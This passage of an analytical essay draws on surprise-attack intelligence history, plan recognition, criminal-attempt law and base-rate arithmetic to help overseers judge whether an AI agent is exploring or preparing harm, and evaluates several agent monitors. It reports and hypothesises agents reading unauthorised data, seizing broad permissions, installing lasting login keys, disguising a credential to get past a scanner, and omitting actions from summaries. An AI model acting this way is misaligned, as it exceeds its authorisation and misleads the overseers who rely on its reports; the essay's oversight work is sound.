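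Mandel and colleagues also examined the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave for each tribe. The ACH group was off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group by 21, a gap that could be chance. Random guesses would have been off by 33. The ACH group was much better at judging how useful each fact was. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the other group. But members of the ACH group who rated the facts well were no more accurate about the tribe, so they had learned which evidence mattered without learning how to combine it. Afterwards, adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging all 50 analysts removed 61% of the error, although averaging improves even random answers by a similar amount.

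Later experiments also failed to show that ACH helps. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was vaguer and more lifelike, with words such as "likely" and informants of mixed reliability. People using ACH were no more consistent in their reasoning than people using no method. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, taught ACH to some of 191 law students, who then judged a suspect's guilt much as the others did.

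None of this tests ACH as it was meant to be used, by experienced analysts facing an enemy who is trying to fool them. The tribe puzzle also supplied all four hypotheses, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of ones they would have missed. Still, ACH made no difference on a tidy puzzle, so it is unlikely to do much better on a messy problem. The part of ACH worth keeping is the habit of asking which explanations each sign helps to distinguish.

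### Pearl Harbor and the problem of noise

When Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) asked how such a well-informed government could have been surprised. Her answer borrows from communications engineering the distinction between signals, which are evidence of a particular danger, and noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence that arrives with them. Signals are easy to pick out afterwards, when the danger they pointed to is known.

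In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which parts of Pearl Harbor. In hindsight this looks like a request for a bombing map. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and officers in Washington put the detail down to Japanese thoroughness. On 27 November, Washington sent the Pacific Fleet an explicit war warning, which named targets in South-East Asia. The army's commander in Hawaii feared sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together where guards could watch them, which made them easy to bomb.

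In terms of Heuer's matrix, the column for an attack on Hawaii was missing, because hardly anyone was treating it as a serious possibility. Most of what American officers saw fitted a Japanese attack in South-East Asia, which did begin within hours of the raid on Hawaii, and they had no reason to ask which signs fitted Hawaii better.

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, objected in 1991 that the Americans had no signal to find, since none of the messages they had read mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. If Kahn is right, they needed better sources more than better analysis. They had better sources six months after the attack, when American codebreakers could read enough of Japan's naval code to set an ambush at Midway. Wohlstetter's account fits the request about the ships, but no analyst could have got the date of the attack from that message.

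### Israel's theory in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the same afternoon in October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies gather, so noise was not the main problem. Its analysts had interpreted what they saw through a theory that Israelis later called "the concept". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's air bases, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

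The theory was based on good intelligence and had probably been true for some years. By the autumn of 1972, however, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had decided on a more limited war that didn't require the aircraft. Israeli analysts kept using the old theory to explain the new evidence. They thought the Egyptian troops at the Suez Canal were holding an exercise and the Syrians were afraid of an Israeli attack. Two days before the war, the Soviet Union began hurriedly flying its advisers' families out of both countries. An exercise was a very poor explanation for this, but military intelligence still called war unlikely until the last hours. Batchelder quotes a post-mortem that described American analysts' conclusions as "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

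A false alarm that spring had made things worse. In April and May 1973, reports reached Israel that Egypt was about to attack. The chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered expensive preparations, while military intelligence, under Eli Zeira, said that war was unlikely. No war came. An expensive false alarm like this can produce the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less readily to the next warning. The episode also raised Zeira's standing and lowered Elazar's, although Zeira would be wrong in October.

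The spring alarm may have been justified, since some historians think Sadat meant to attack in May and put it off. When a predicted attack doesn't happen, the analysts may have been mistaken, the enemy may have changed its plans, or the defender's preparations may have deterred it. The people deciding how far to trust the next warning usually can't tell which.

Leaders who wait for a sign of attack that nobody could misread may not be able to agree on what would count as one. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, which uses Pearl Harbor and 1973 as its examples, describes a planning meeting where American officers tried to define such a sign. They contested each other's definitions and were still arguing after more than 90 minutes.

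### October 7, 2023

The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) lists the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 alongside Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. But the New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan, about 40 pages long, more than a year before the attack. The plan described a barrage of rockets, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns on the border, and a mass assault through the fence. Hamas followed it closely, and its fighters and their allies killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages.

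Israeli officers had considered the plan an aspiration beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023, an analyst in the army's signals intelligence unit reported that a recent Hamas exercise matched the plan. According to the Times, a colonel praised the analyst's work but called the scenario imaginary.

The evidence about what Hamas wanted was unusually good, but the officers discounted it because they judged that Hamas could not carry out its plan. Many officials also believed that Hamas preferred to keep governing Gaza in relative calm, and its behaviour over the previous two years seemed to support this. The officers were right that a written plan is weak evidence of intent, since armies write plans for many wars they never fight. A rehearsal of the same plan is stronger evidence, because it takes time and shows that somebody is working on the missing capability. The night before the attack,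 Israeli officers noticed that phones in Gaza were switching to Israeli SIM cards. This had happened before without an attack, and they discussed it but did not raise a general alarm.

### Able Archer 83

A government can also do great damage by wrongly concluding that an attack is coming. In November 1983, when relations with the Soviet Union were at their worst in twenty years, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Moscow had its own indicator list. Since 1981, in an operation called RYAN, it had asked its intelligence officers in Western capitals to report signs of a nuclear first strike, such as lights burning late in government offices or an unusual drive for blood donors.

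The list was poor, because ministries work late and hospitals ask for blood for many reasons. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, said officers reported such things without believing they meant anything, because Moscow wanted reports. The people who read the reports in Moscow then had a file full of indications.

During the exercise the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response, and the exercise ended without incident.

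After forty years of research, historians still disagree about what Soviet leaders were thinking and how close the two sides came to war. Perroots had to choose how to respond within days. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 a presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence and disagreed, writing that the United States might have inadvertently put relations on a "hair trigger". Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses Soviet-bloc records to argue that the leaders never took the exercise for an attack. The evidence for the aircraft alert is solid, but the evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid is thinner and relies heavily on Gordievsky.

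### Ukraine, 2022

American and British intelligence predicted Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine and said so publicly for months. By then Russia had well over 100,000 troops at the border, and anyone could buy satellite photographs of them. Many officials in Paris, Berlin and Kyiv saw the same build-up but thought Vladimir Putin was bluffing.

The evidence that persuaded Washington and London was mostly hidden from the public. The Washington Post later reported that President Biden's advisers had told him in October 2021 about intercepted messages, human sources and Russian plans to attack from several directions. In January the British government announced that it knew of a Russian scheme to install a friendly leader in Kyiv, and American officials said that blood supplies had reached Russian troops. In February Washington said that Russia was planning to fake a video as a pretext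 for attacking.

Hidden preparations were much better evidence than troops of whether Russia meant to invade Ukraine or only to put pressure on it. Tanks on a border work as a threat because people can see them, so they fit either plan. Secretly choosing who will govern Kyiv afterwards doesn't help a bluffer unless he expects the other side to find out. But evidence of hidden preparations was also the hardest to share, because showing it could expose the source, so the allies were not all assessing the same evidence.

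The doubters had serious reasons. Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected conquering Ukraine to have a "monstrous" cost and thought Russia had other options. The force also looked too small to occupy a country of about 40 million people. Both points were correct, and Russia failed to take Kyiv. But the doubters wrongly assumed that Putin saw it the same way, when he seems to have expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. This case fits the row about reserves in the matrix above, because a government that misjudges its enemy can invade without the forces it needs.

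There had also been false alarms. Russia had massed about as many troops in the spring of 2021 and then announced that they were going home. Europeans remembered that American and British intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, also worried that talk of war would cause a panic and wreck the economy.

American officials were right about Russia's intent but badly wrong about capability, expecting Kyiv to fall within days. Their warning didn't prevent the war, but it gave allies time to send weapons and prepare sanctions. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning outcomes lie on a spectrum from complete failure to full success, and the Ukraine warning belongs closer to success.

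### Are missed attacks inevitable?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures of this kind will always happen. The evidence before an attack is ambiguous, so people have to interpret it using what they already believe. Sensible people hold on to those beliefs because they are usually right. A government that wants to miss fewer attacks can sound the alarm on less evidence, but then it will have more false alarms. Its leaders will learn to ignore the alarms, making the system less sensitive than intended.

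Betts also finds problems with the other proposed cures. Always assuming the worst is ruinously expensive and may provoke the enemy, a fear that arose over Able Archer five years later. Inviting more competing views makes the picture more ambiguous and lets leaders pick the view they like. A devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the prevailing opinion, soon becomes a formality. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit of devil's advocates after 1973, and it still existed when Hamas attacked in October 2023. Betts concludes that governments can reduce failures slightly, but should also make sure they can survive being surprised.

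The point about thresholds is hard to dispute as long as the evidence stays the same. If analysts can't tell an exercise from an invasion, any rule that catches more invasions will also catch more exercises. But better evidence can reduce both misses and false alarms. The codebreakers before Midway and the spies before the invasion of Ukraine gave their governments signs that distinguished between the hypotheses. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Erik Dahl (2013) compared successful warnings with failures and found that the successes depended on precise information and on leaders who were ready to listen. His comparison also exposes a bias in the literature, which is mostly about disasters. Betts shows that failures will occur, but we can't learn how often from studying only famous failures.

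Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, accepts that surprise may be inevitable and argues that analysts should help officials decide which threats deserve preparation before there is any specific sign of them. Proctor (2024) likewise holds that warning has to produce a response, not just a correct forecast. On this view, Israel could have been much safer in 1973 with more troops at the canal, even if its analysts had made the same mistakes. Such preparation is probably the best reply to Betts, though it is expensive and someone still has to choose which threats to prepare for.

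An AI agent opening a credential file is a little like tanks at the border, alarming but consistent with most of the possible explanations. The agent's overseer can ask, as Heuer did, which explanations a sign helps tell apart, and can list those explanations before there is any alert. Because a mistaken block does so little harm, overseers can act on weaker evidence than Elazar could. They will probably also get far more false alarms than any government does, which leaves them more exposed to the cry-wolf effect.

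## Which signs in an agent's conduct separate exploring from preparing?

American warning analysts revised their indicator lists after watching the Soviet Union prepare a real invasion. Overseers of AI agents have few confirmed cases of an agent preparing harm, but they have thousands of sessions in which agents with harmless instructions went out of scope. Although these sessions can't show what an attack looks like, they show which alarming steps agents take even without harmful instructions. Those steps deserve less weight as signs of attack preparation.

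### Eight signs

The ratings in the last column are judgements, and the reasons for them follow the table.

| Sign | Innocent explanation that most often produces it | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes a step the task doesn't need | It is gathering background in case it helps | Low |
| It collects more access than it uses | The broadest permission is the one most certain to work | Moderate |
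| It makes access last beyond the session | The job is long or has to run again | High, unless the user asked for something recurring |
| It puts files or accounts somewhere else | The usual destination failed | Moderate |
| It hides or relabels what it did | It is tidying up, or getting round a control that blocks the task | High if it misleads the people overseeing it |
| It recruits other agents or people | It is splitting up a large job or asking for help | Low, unless the request goes beyond what the user asked for |
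| It carries on after the task is done | Nobody told it where to stop | Moderate |
| It doesn't report access it wasn't meant to have | Its summary covers the result and omits the route | Low, though a prompt report is good evidence of innocence |

Taking steps the task doesn't need is the weakest sign of preparation because harmless agents do it so often. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that the user hadn't authorised. In one task, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact's record but also searches a manager's mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read data beyond its authorisation in 45% of runs, though nobody had told it to do harm. Even if every agent preparing an attack read unauthorised data, such reading would be only 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2, times as likely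 from one of them as from a harmless agent. The same model continued beyond the period its task covered in 15% of runs, so that behaviour would be at most about 6.5 times as likely from an agent preparing an attack.

Cao and colleagues designed their tasks to tempt agents, so both signs should be rarer in ordinary work and more informative when they appear. The kind of job also matters. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) recommends treating unexpected reads of stored secrets by a data-processing job as an early warning. This makes sense because such a job has almost no reason to open them, but a coding agent often needs to.

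An agent can collect too much access out of convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the request was for read-only access to billing data, but Claude tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The monitor blocked it. Nothing suggests that Claude planned to use the rest of the account, since the broader role would also have let it read the billing data. Excess access is a stronger sign of preparation when an agent keeps adding it in separate steps and leaves it unused. An overseer should count those steps rather than the passwords collected, because opening one file may expose fifty.

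Setting up lasting access is harder to explain as exploration. An agent that will finish its task this afternoon gains nothing from a login key that still works next month. Some tasks, such as setting up a nightly backup, do need lasting access, but then the user normally mentions that the job repeats. By default, Anthropic blocks its agents from installing login keys or scheduled jobs that would keep access open, and from switching off logging, whatever the motive.

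Files in odd places have more innocent causes than one might expect. In another case that Anthropic's monitor caught, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. It chose a terrible destination, but it was still trying to deliver the report. Credentials in an odd place look worse, since hardly any task ends with delivering a password. But Anthropic's log of misbehaviour includes an agent that copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, which the company attributed to overeagerness. Staging therefore gets only a moderate rating.

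When an agent conceals something, the overseer should ask whom it misled. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that disguised a credential to get it past an automated scanner, while openly telling the user that it was doing so. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to its assigned problem. That is serious misconduct, but it fits an agent pursuing its task by forbidden means. Deleting a log or describing a login as a routine test does not fit that explanation, because neither helps with the task. A false summary can still be an ordinary mistake, so the overseer should check whether the errors all hide the same action.

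Many agents routinely recruit other agents to do parts of a job. This is risky because the helper can't tell what the user authorised. Anthropic explains that the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in it looks approved. Anthropic's monitor therefore checks the instruction when the first agent hands over the work. A careful agent should often ask a person for access, but the request becomes suspicious if the agent misstates who needs the access or why.

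Continuing after the task is done is more informative than reading too much at the start, because an agent that has finished no longer needs to learn about its environment. Cao and colleagues found that unauthorised reading peaked between 20% and 50% of the way through a session, while widening or prolonging the task was most common between 60% and 80%. But harmless agents do both, and a request such as "make the tests more reliable" has no obvious end.

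Prompt reporting is stronger evidence of exploring than silence is of preparing. An agent that reports finding a working administrator password loses most of the benefit, because the overseer can change the password. An agent that doesn't report one may simply have written a short summary. However, an agent that expected to be found out could report one password and keep another secret.

The list covers both halves of the definition of attack preparation. Surplus access, lasting access, staged files and recruited helpers show that the agent has secured some means. Unneeded steps, concealment, carrying on and silence are evidence of what the means are for. An overseer needs both kinds of evidence to show that an agent is preparing an attack.

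### The failing build, checked against the list

Suppose the credential file in the failing-build case holds twelve passwords, and the agent has tried one of them on a server when the alert arrives. The agent now has more access than its task needs, but it got all of it by opening a single file. It hasn't set up lasting access, copied anything elsewhere, hidden a command or brought in another agent. The build is still broken, so the agent hasn't continued working after finishing its task, and it has had no chance to report.

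The overseer still has to check whether the project's build instructions name the file. If they don't, the most likely explanations are that the agent was confused or took a forbidden shortcut, because it immediately used the password on a machine that might fix the build.

Now suppose that nobody blocks the login. After the build passes, the agent adds its own login key to the server, and its summary to the developer reads "fixed a dependency problem". The agent has given itself lasting access, continued after the repair was done, and left the login out of its report. It may have added the key to stop tomorrow's build from failing in the same way, but then we would expect it to mention the key, since the developer would need to know about it.

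None of these signs can distinguish an agent pursuing its own purpose from a hijacked one, because planted instructions to install a key and keep quiet about it would produce the same log.

### Inferring a goal from part of a plan

A list treats each sign separately, but a step often makes sense only as part of a plan. In AI research on plan recognition, researchers infer an actor's goal from some of its actions by looking for the goal that would make those actions efficient. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) describes this as planning in reverse, because it starts from the actions and searches for the goal.

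The first systems compared actions with a plan library, a catalogue of known ways to reach each goal. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) traces this approach to work by Kautz and Allen in 1986. Geib and Goldman brought plan recognition to intrusion detection in 2001. It is useful there because, according to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a system that has identified an attacker's goal can take counter-measures. *SoK* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection, lists work by Qin and Lee from 2004 on predicting attack plans. A plan library is a weak tool for this purpose because it contains only the plans that somebody thought to write down.

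Ramírez and Geffner removed the need for a library of plans in 2009 and 2010. For each possible goal, their method compares the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions with the most efficient plan that doesn't. If including the actions takes little or no extra effort, they fit the goal. If they are a long detour, they count against it. Listing every machine on the network is a detour for an agent fixing a typo in the code, but not for one that intends to move between machines.

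Working out all those plans takes a lot of computing. Pereira and colleagues found a cheaper method that uses landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a goal must take at some point, whichever plan they follow. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, give the score for a goal *G* as

score(*G*) = landmarks of *G* observed so far ÷ all landmarks of *G*

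and the goal with the highest score wins. Here is a simplified version for the failing build, counting the attempted login as a step:

| Possible goal | Landmarks | Score at the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a fault in the code | Read the log, change the code, rerun the build | 1/3 |
| Repair a build that needs a protected server | Read the log, get the password, log in, rerun the build | 3/4 |
| Secure a login for later use | Get a password, check that it works, store it outside the session | 2/3 |

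If the fault is in the code, securing a login scores 2/3 and repairing the build scores 1/3. If the build needs the protected server, repairing the build scores 3/4 and securing a login still scores 2/3. The agent takes the same actions in both cases, and which goal scores higher depends on a fact about the build that the overseer has to look up. The score also ignores how common each goal is, and the same omission caused problems for Heuer's method in the tribe puzzle.

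Gusmão and colleagues tested how early this kind of inference works, using four standard planning puzzles with about 14 possible goals on average. The landmark method ranked the true goal first (alone or tied) 45% of the time with 10% of the actions visible, 69% with half visible, and 99% with all visible. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which has since been replaced by stronger models, went from 47% to 79%. The older GPT-4o stayed near 45% even with all the actions visible, so it was apparently relying on general plausibility rather than on the actions.

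An overseer's position is probably worse than these figures suggest. The visible actions were drawn from throughout each plan, whereas an overseer who has seen a tenth of a session has seen only its opening. The puzzles also listed every possible goal, and their actors followed sensible plans, while agents built on language models repeat themselves and wander. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), discussing a related method, questions whether assumptions of near-optimal behaviour hold for such agents. Most plan recognition also assumes that the actor doesn't know it is being observed or doesn't care, but an agent preparing harm has the most reason to care.

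Researchers have begun to apply the idea to agents anyway. ChainWatch, a system described in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), fits an agent's sequence of tool calls to a six-stage kill chain. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring unobserved stages from observed events. But a benign agent that lists machines and then opens a password file will also fit the early stages.

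*AgentBrew* (2026) may be more useful to overseers, although its purpose is to produce training data. It removes the agent's commentary from a recorded session and uses a language model to infer what instruction the remaining actions carried out. The commentary is removed because it follows the original instruction and may describe progress that never happened. An overseer could do the same and compare the inferred instruction with the real one. For example, the real instruction might be only to repair the build, while the inferred one is "repair the build and create a second way into the server". However, the method only accounts for what the agent achieved, so it would miss preparations that failed.

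### Watching whole sessions

After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the session so far and can pause it, because checks on single actions had let through sequences that nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed earlier misconduct, the new safeguards caught considerably more of it, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. In one of the missed cases, the model was only exploring. It noticed that a machine it had been using was gone, then logged in to others belonging to the same employee and tried to log in to colleagues' machines, "without a good reason to do so".

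The user's request is the most useful context for judging a single action. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) had five professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, label 4,897 actions by security agents as in or out of scope. The tasks tempted agents to cross a stated boundary, and 7.7% of the actions did. Eight AI models judged the same actions. Most caught almost none of the violations when they saw only a general policy, but the models caught between 60% and 94% once they could also read the user's request. Qu and colleagues found that stating the scope also restrained the agent in every model they could compare.

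Adding the agent's earlier commands had mixed effects. The open model GLM-5.2 caught 87% of violations, up from 79%, and half its alerts were right, up from 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 43% of violations, down from 81%, although more of its alerts were right. The best combination scored 0.66 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The human testers averaged 0.78 when scored against the majority view of their peers. They disagreed on about one action in eight, so some of these boundaries are unclear even to experts who have seen the whole session.

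*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from memory. Its monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It estimates the chance of a violation within the next few steps, using a separate model for each type of task. In 72 test sessions, it caught 94.7% of those that ended in a violation and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. An AI model judging each step in isolation caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%.

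These figures are weaker evidence about memory than they seem, because the type of task predicts most of the violations. Every communication task in the full set of 357 sessions ended in a violation, as did 80% of the data-handling tasks, but only 3 to 4% of the debugging and system administration tasks did. Flagging every communication and data-handling session before it began would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe sessions, about as good as the monitor. The labels are also crude, because they depend mostly on which tools and files the agent used and can't reflect whether it removed the private details before sending an email.

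There is better evidence that some context helps and that too much can hurt. *StepShield* (2026) measures how often a monitor catches a rogue agent early enough to intervene. An AI monitor scored 0.52 when it saw only the current step, 0.59 with five steps of history, and 0.55 with the whole session. Its score fell from 0.71 in sessions of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 in sessions of 15 to 20. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of up to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-session results gave no sign of this drop, so an overseer has to test a monitor on sessions as long as those it will monitor in use.

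People also get worse at refusing dangerous commands as a session goes on. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused about 17% of these commands early on, but about 5% after fifty or more requests.

A monitor's score also depends heavily on what it has to tell apart. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on agents told to carry out a hidden side task during ordinary work and on agents given only the ordinary work. The best monitors that read only the agents' actions reached an AUROC of nearly 98%. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad step a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 50%. But the side tasks were assigned, and the honest agents had none. An overseer of the failing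 build has to tell an agent preparing harm from one overstepping to be helpful, and both may open the same file.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) comes closer to that problem by examining whether a session still matches the task the user authorised. Signals from individual steps weren't enough to determine this. Even a method that could determine it would only separate authorised work from everything else, and the overseer would still have to work out why the agent had departed from its task.

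### What the law of attempt asks for

Criminal courts have long had to make a similar distinction, because a person studying the doors of a bank may be a robber or an architect. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, allows a conviction for attempt if the accused intended the crime and took a "substantial step" towards it. Section 5.01, as Open Casebook reproduces it, lists conduct that may qualify, but only if it is "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose". The list includes following the intended victim, reconnoitring the place of the intended crime, and possessing materials for the crime that serve no lawful purpose in the circumstances. This last test is similar to checking whether an agent's task needs the step.

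English law sets a later threshold. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, summarised in LawTeacher's *R v Geddes*, the accused must intend the offence and do an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to it. In *Regina v Campbell (Tony)* (1991), a man had travelled to a post office and was walking towards the door. The court held that this was mere preparation even if he still meant to rob it. Geddes had gone into the boys' toilets of a school where he had no business, with a knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal accepted that he meant to commit a crime but overturned his conviction for attempted false imprisonment, as PastPaperHero recounts. In a later case, reported in LCCSA's *CHRISTOPHER JOHN MOORE v DIRECTOR OF PUBLIC PROSECUTIONS (2010)*, the court suggested that the act must be close enough to the final one to count as carrying out the plan.

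An English court asks how near the accused came to committing the offence, while a court applying the American code looks at what the accused has already done. According to vLex's treatise chapter *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, the theory behind the American test is that somebody who takes purposeful steps towards a crime is dangerous even when far from completing it. This test suits overseers better. Under the English one, an agent that had collected the passwords, stored them outside its session and created a spare account might still be merely preparing, and an overseer who waited for more could lose the server.

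English law partly makes up for this by making some preparations offences in themselves. According to a judgment published by The National Archives, section 14 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 does this to protect children. Anthropic's ban on lasting access is similar, because the monitor can block the login key without first determining what the agent is planning.

Another idea from the case law that applies to agents is that a step can't corroborate itself. In *People v. Terrell*, an Illinois case, the court upheld a conviction for attempted armed robbery of a man found near a service station with a gun and a stocking that could serve as a mask. A dissenting judge objected that the majority had used the same facts to prove both his purpose and his substantial step. An overseer makes this mistake by concluding that an agent was preparing an attack because it opened the password file, and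 then reasoning that it opened the file because it was preparing an attack.

An agent's conduct is easier to interpret when the overseer already has evidence of its plan. A New Zealand court, quoted in an update to an Oxford University Press textbook (2018), held that clear intent doesn't turn preparation into an attempt but makes it easier to tell which of the two an act is. Similarly, if an overseer has found planted instructions telling agents to collect passwords, an otherwise ambiguous login becomes much easier to interpret.

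For an agent, corroboration would mean evidence of purpose from something other than the step that raised the alert. In the failing-build case, the opened file shows that the agent has the means, and more alerts about the same file would add nothing. The suspicion would gain support if the agent left a login key on the server or omitted the login from its summary. It would also gain support if the overseer found other copies of the model collecting passwords during unrelated tasks, or saw the agent use a decoy, a planted credential with no legitimate use.

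How much corroboration to require depends on the overseer's next action. Courts require a lot because a conviction can mean prison, whereas a blocked login only makes the agent try again. vLex's *§ 27.06 Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts* notes that even criminal law may intervene earlier when the threatened crime is more serious. By the same reasoning, an overseer can block the agent's login based on the opened file alone, but should look for independent evidence before telling the model's developer that the agent was preparing an attack.

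## How likely is it that an alarm is right?

An overseer can calculate how much independent evidence to require that an agent is preparing an attack. The calculation has to start from how rare such agents are, which people tend to leave out.

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) introduces the problem with a medical test. The test gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because among 10,000 people, about 100 healthy people test positive along with the one who is sick.

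Axelsson then applied the same arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for intruders. He imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. If a detector catches all 20 of those records and wrongly flags about one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are right. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are right. The catch rate matters much less. A detector that catches only 70% of the intruders' records, but still wrongly flags just one harmless record in 100,000, is right in 58% of its alarms.

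Several detectors whose published results Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for his imaginary office, whose figures he chose himself. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that Axelsson's argument still applied and that people still had no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate is. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but studies of people running power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

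### Ten sessions in ten million

Suppose a company's agents run ten million sessions, and in ten of them an agent is preparing to cause harm. The company's monitor catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, and the false alarm rate is optimistic, since SafetyDrift's was more than a hundred times higher.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
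|---|---|---|
| Agent preparing harm | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Harmless agent | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

About one alarm in a thousand is right, and someone would have to read all 10,000. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, about 50 sessions a week reach Anthropic's human reviewers after automatic filtering. At that pace, reviewers would need nearly four years to read the 10,000 alarms.

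The same calculation is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio of a sign is its diagnosticity as a number: the probability of seeing it if harm is being prepared, divided by the probability of seeing it if not. To update on a sign, an overseer multiplies:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The monitor's likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. The odds before the alarm are about one to a million, so afterwards they are about one to 1,010. The alarm is strong evidence, but it is still probably false because the odds beforehand were so low.

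The monitor's alarms would be far more reliable if the behavior it flags were more common. Anthropic checked about 1,600 transcripts of AI agents doing safety research and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. At that base rate, an alarm from a monitor with the same error rates would be right 96% of the time. In the failing-build case, an overseer can therefore be fairly sure that the agent broke a rule and still think it very unlikely that the agent is preparing an attack.

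*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark (2026)* points out that benchmarks contain far more bad behaviour than real use does, so the share of alarms that are right in a benchmark is a poor guide to the share in deployment. In the ScopeJudge tests, for example, 7.7% of the actions were out of scope, and half of GLM-5.2's alerts were right when it was given the agent's earlier commands. Those results imply a likelihood ratio of about 12, so if only one action in a million were out of scope, about one alert in 83,000 would be right.

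### Adding more signs

Suppose the overseer now checks the flagged sessions for a login key that the agent has left on a server. Every agent preparing harm leaves one, and so does one in a hundred of the harmless flagged agents, which gives the key a likelihood ratio of 100. The check leaves 100 of the 10,000 false alarms and all ten true ones, so the chance that any given remaining alarm is right is about 9%.

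Next, the overseer reads the agents' summaries and keeps only the sessions where the summary leaves out the login. If this check also has a likelihood ratio of 100, one harmless session remains alongside the ten harmful ones, and the chance that a remaining session is harmful rises to about 91%.

But multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the signs are independent. This means that a harmless agent that leaves a key must be no more likely than other harmless agents to write an incomplete summary. That is doubtful in the failing build. If the build needs a protected server every night, that need alone could lead a harmless agent to set off the alarm, leave the key and omit the login from its summary.

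The next table shows how much this matters. It starts from the 100 harmless sessions in which the agent left a key.

| Share of these whose summary also omits the login | Harmless sessions left | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the signs are independent) | 1 | 91% |
| 10% | 10 | 50% |
| 50% | 50 | 17% |
| 100% (the signs always come together) | 100 | 9% |

In the last row, the summary adds no evidence. An overseer who tested the two signs separately wouldn't notice, because each would still have a likelihood ratio of 100. The overseer can find out by measuring how common a sign is among harmless sessions that already show the others. Measuring it across all harmless sessions makes the sign look like stronger evidence than it is, because most of those sessions involve easy tasks where nothing went wrong.

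Alarms in real sessions cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second (2026)* describes a detector set to flag 5% of an agent's calls. If the flags were independent, about 69% of sessions would have had at least one. Only 59% did, because the flags tended to fall in the same sessions.

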